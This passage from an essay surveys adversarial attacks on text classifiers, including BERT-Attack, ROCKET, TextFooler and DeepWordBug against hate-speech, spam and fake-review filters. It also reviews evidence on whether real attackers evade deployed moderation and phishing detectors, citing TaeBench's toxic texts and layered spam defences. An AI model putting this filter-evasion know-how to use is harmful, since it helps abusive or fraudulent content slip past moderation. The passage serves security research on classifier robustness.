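| Amazon beauty reviews | BERT-Attack | 43.0% | 1,625 | 3,800 |
| Amazon beauty reviews | ROCKET | 38.7% | 219 | 565 |

Hate speech fits Chen and colleagues' argument best. The target of an insult will understand it with a space in the middle of a word, and the sender doesn't care whether it looks odd, so 15 minutes of hand-editing would be pointless. Aiming for naturalness can even spoil the insult. In one of their examples, PWWS replaces the swearing in a tweet with "bally topographic", which is no more natural than the original with a few stray characters. ROCKET also needs about a tenth as many queries per success as BERT-Attack. DeepWordBug, the typo attack by Gao and colleagues, was stronger on these tweets, reaching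 85.4% at its more aggressive setting, but like ROCKET it makes visible typos.

None of the attacks works well on spam. TextFooler, which changed most of BERT's labels on news articles in its own paper, succeeded on 0.2% of these emails. The classifier was 99.3% accurate before the attacks, and the emails may contain so many signs of spam that changing a few words isn't enough. Gilmer and colleagues' point matters most here, because a spammer can write a new message without any of the old signs. Unlike a phishing email, an advertisement for cheap pills can probably still work with some strange wording. Even a 1.1% success rate could be profitable for a spammer who sends millions of messages without testing them.

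The example of fake reviews supports Dyrmishi and colleagues, because a fake review has to persuade shoppers that a real customer wrote it. One that ends in a string of unrelated cheerful words is worthless even if the platform publishes it, so ROCKET's 38.7% is weak evidence about usable fake reviews. The dataset is also an imperfect stand-in for fake reviews, because its labels record whether Amazon had verified each review, and an unverified review may be honest. Someone who wants natural reviews can hire writers or use a language model instead of starting from a review that the filter has blocked. Liang and colleagues' editing method suits a narrower case, such as a seller with a few long reviews that must keep certain claims.

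In all three cases, an outsider would need a substitute classifier before using gradients. Anyone can use the simple methods, which take much less preparation.

### Evasion of deployed filters

None of the cases described here shows a real attacker using gradients to get past a text filter. The known methods are simple tricks, many of them old. Gilmer and colleagues mention spammers who put their message in an image attachment, which bypasses text analysis. Chen and colleagues collected examples of social media users disguising their words and based ROCKET's rules partly on them.

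Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse of AI systems, and found no evidence of attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the few others that the researchers looked at closely, they found techniques that attackers have known for decades.

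This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it could miss well-made adversarial examples, which can leave a classifier confident in the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues' edited texts received their wrong labels with an average confidence of 84.7%, so texts like theirs might never have reached the experts. In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

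Their account of Facebook's spam detection gives a better reason to expect few such attacks. A post passes through several layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated test queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few posts reach. The result is delayed, and an attacker whose post disappears may not know which layer removed it or why, so the step-by-step feedback that PWWS and TextFooler rely on isn't available. Even a perfect edit to the wording doesn't help if an earlier layer has already blocked the account.

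In the anti-phishing challenge of MLSEC 2021, teams had to evade a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners may have worked longer to save queries, but success rates and query counts don't measure that extra time.

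The newer evidence comes from researchers testing deployed systems. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) collected toxic texts that detectors tend to miss and tried them on current moderation models and commercial moderation services. Up to 77% got through. The researchers didn't have to search for new edits against each service, so anyone with such a collection could do the same, though the result doesn't show that anyone has. Adding these texts to a detector's training data cut the success rate of attacks from 75% to below 15%.

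Two other recent papers discuss gradients, but for different kinds of filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used the GCG attack on a malware detector in commercial use. It accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients and suggests that they could make random changes and keep the best one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeats the claim, from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. The claim is therefore not based on a new search of incidents from 2025 or 2026.

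These sources also document no case of an attacker using a language model to rewrite text to get it past a deployed filter. This is much weaker evidence that attackers don't use the method than the lack of documented gradient use is, because the phishing pages date from July 2022, before fluent rewriting was cheap. A rewritten advertisement would also be hard to recognise, since it needn't contain a misspelling, a strange synonym or any other sign that a person didn't write it.
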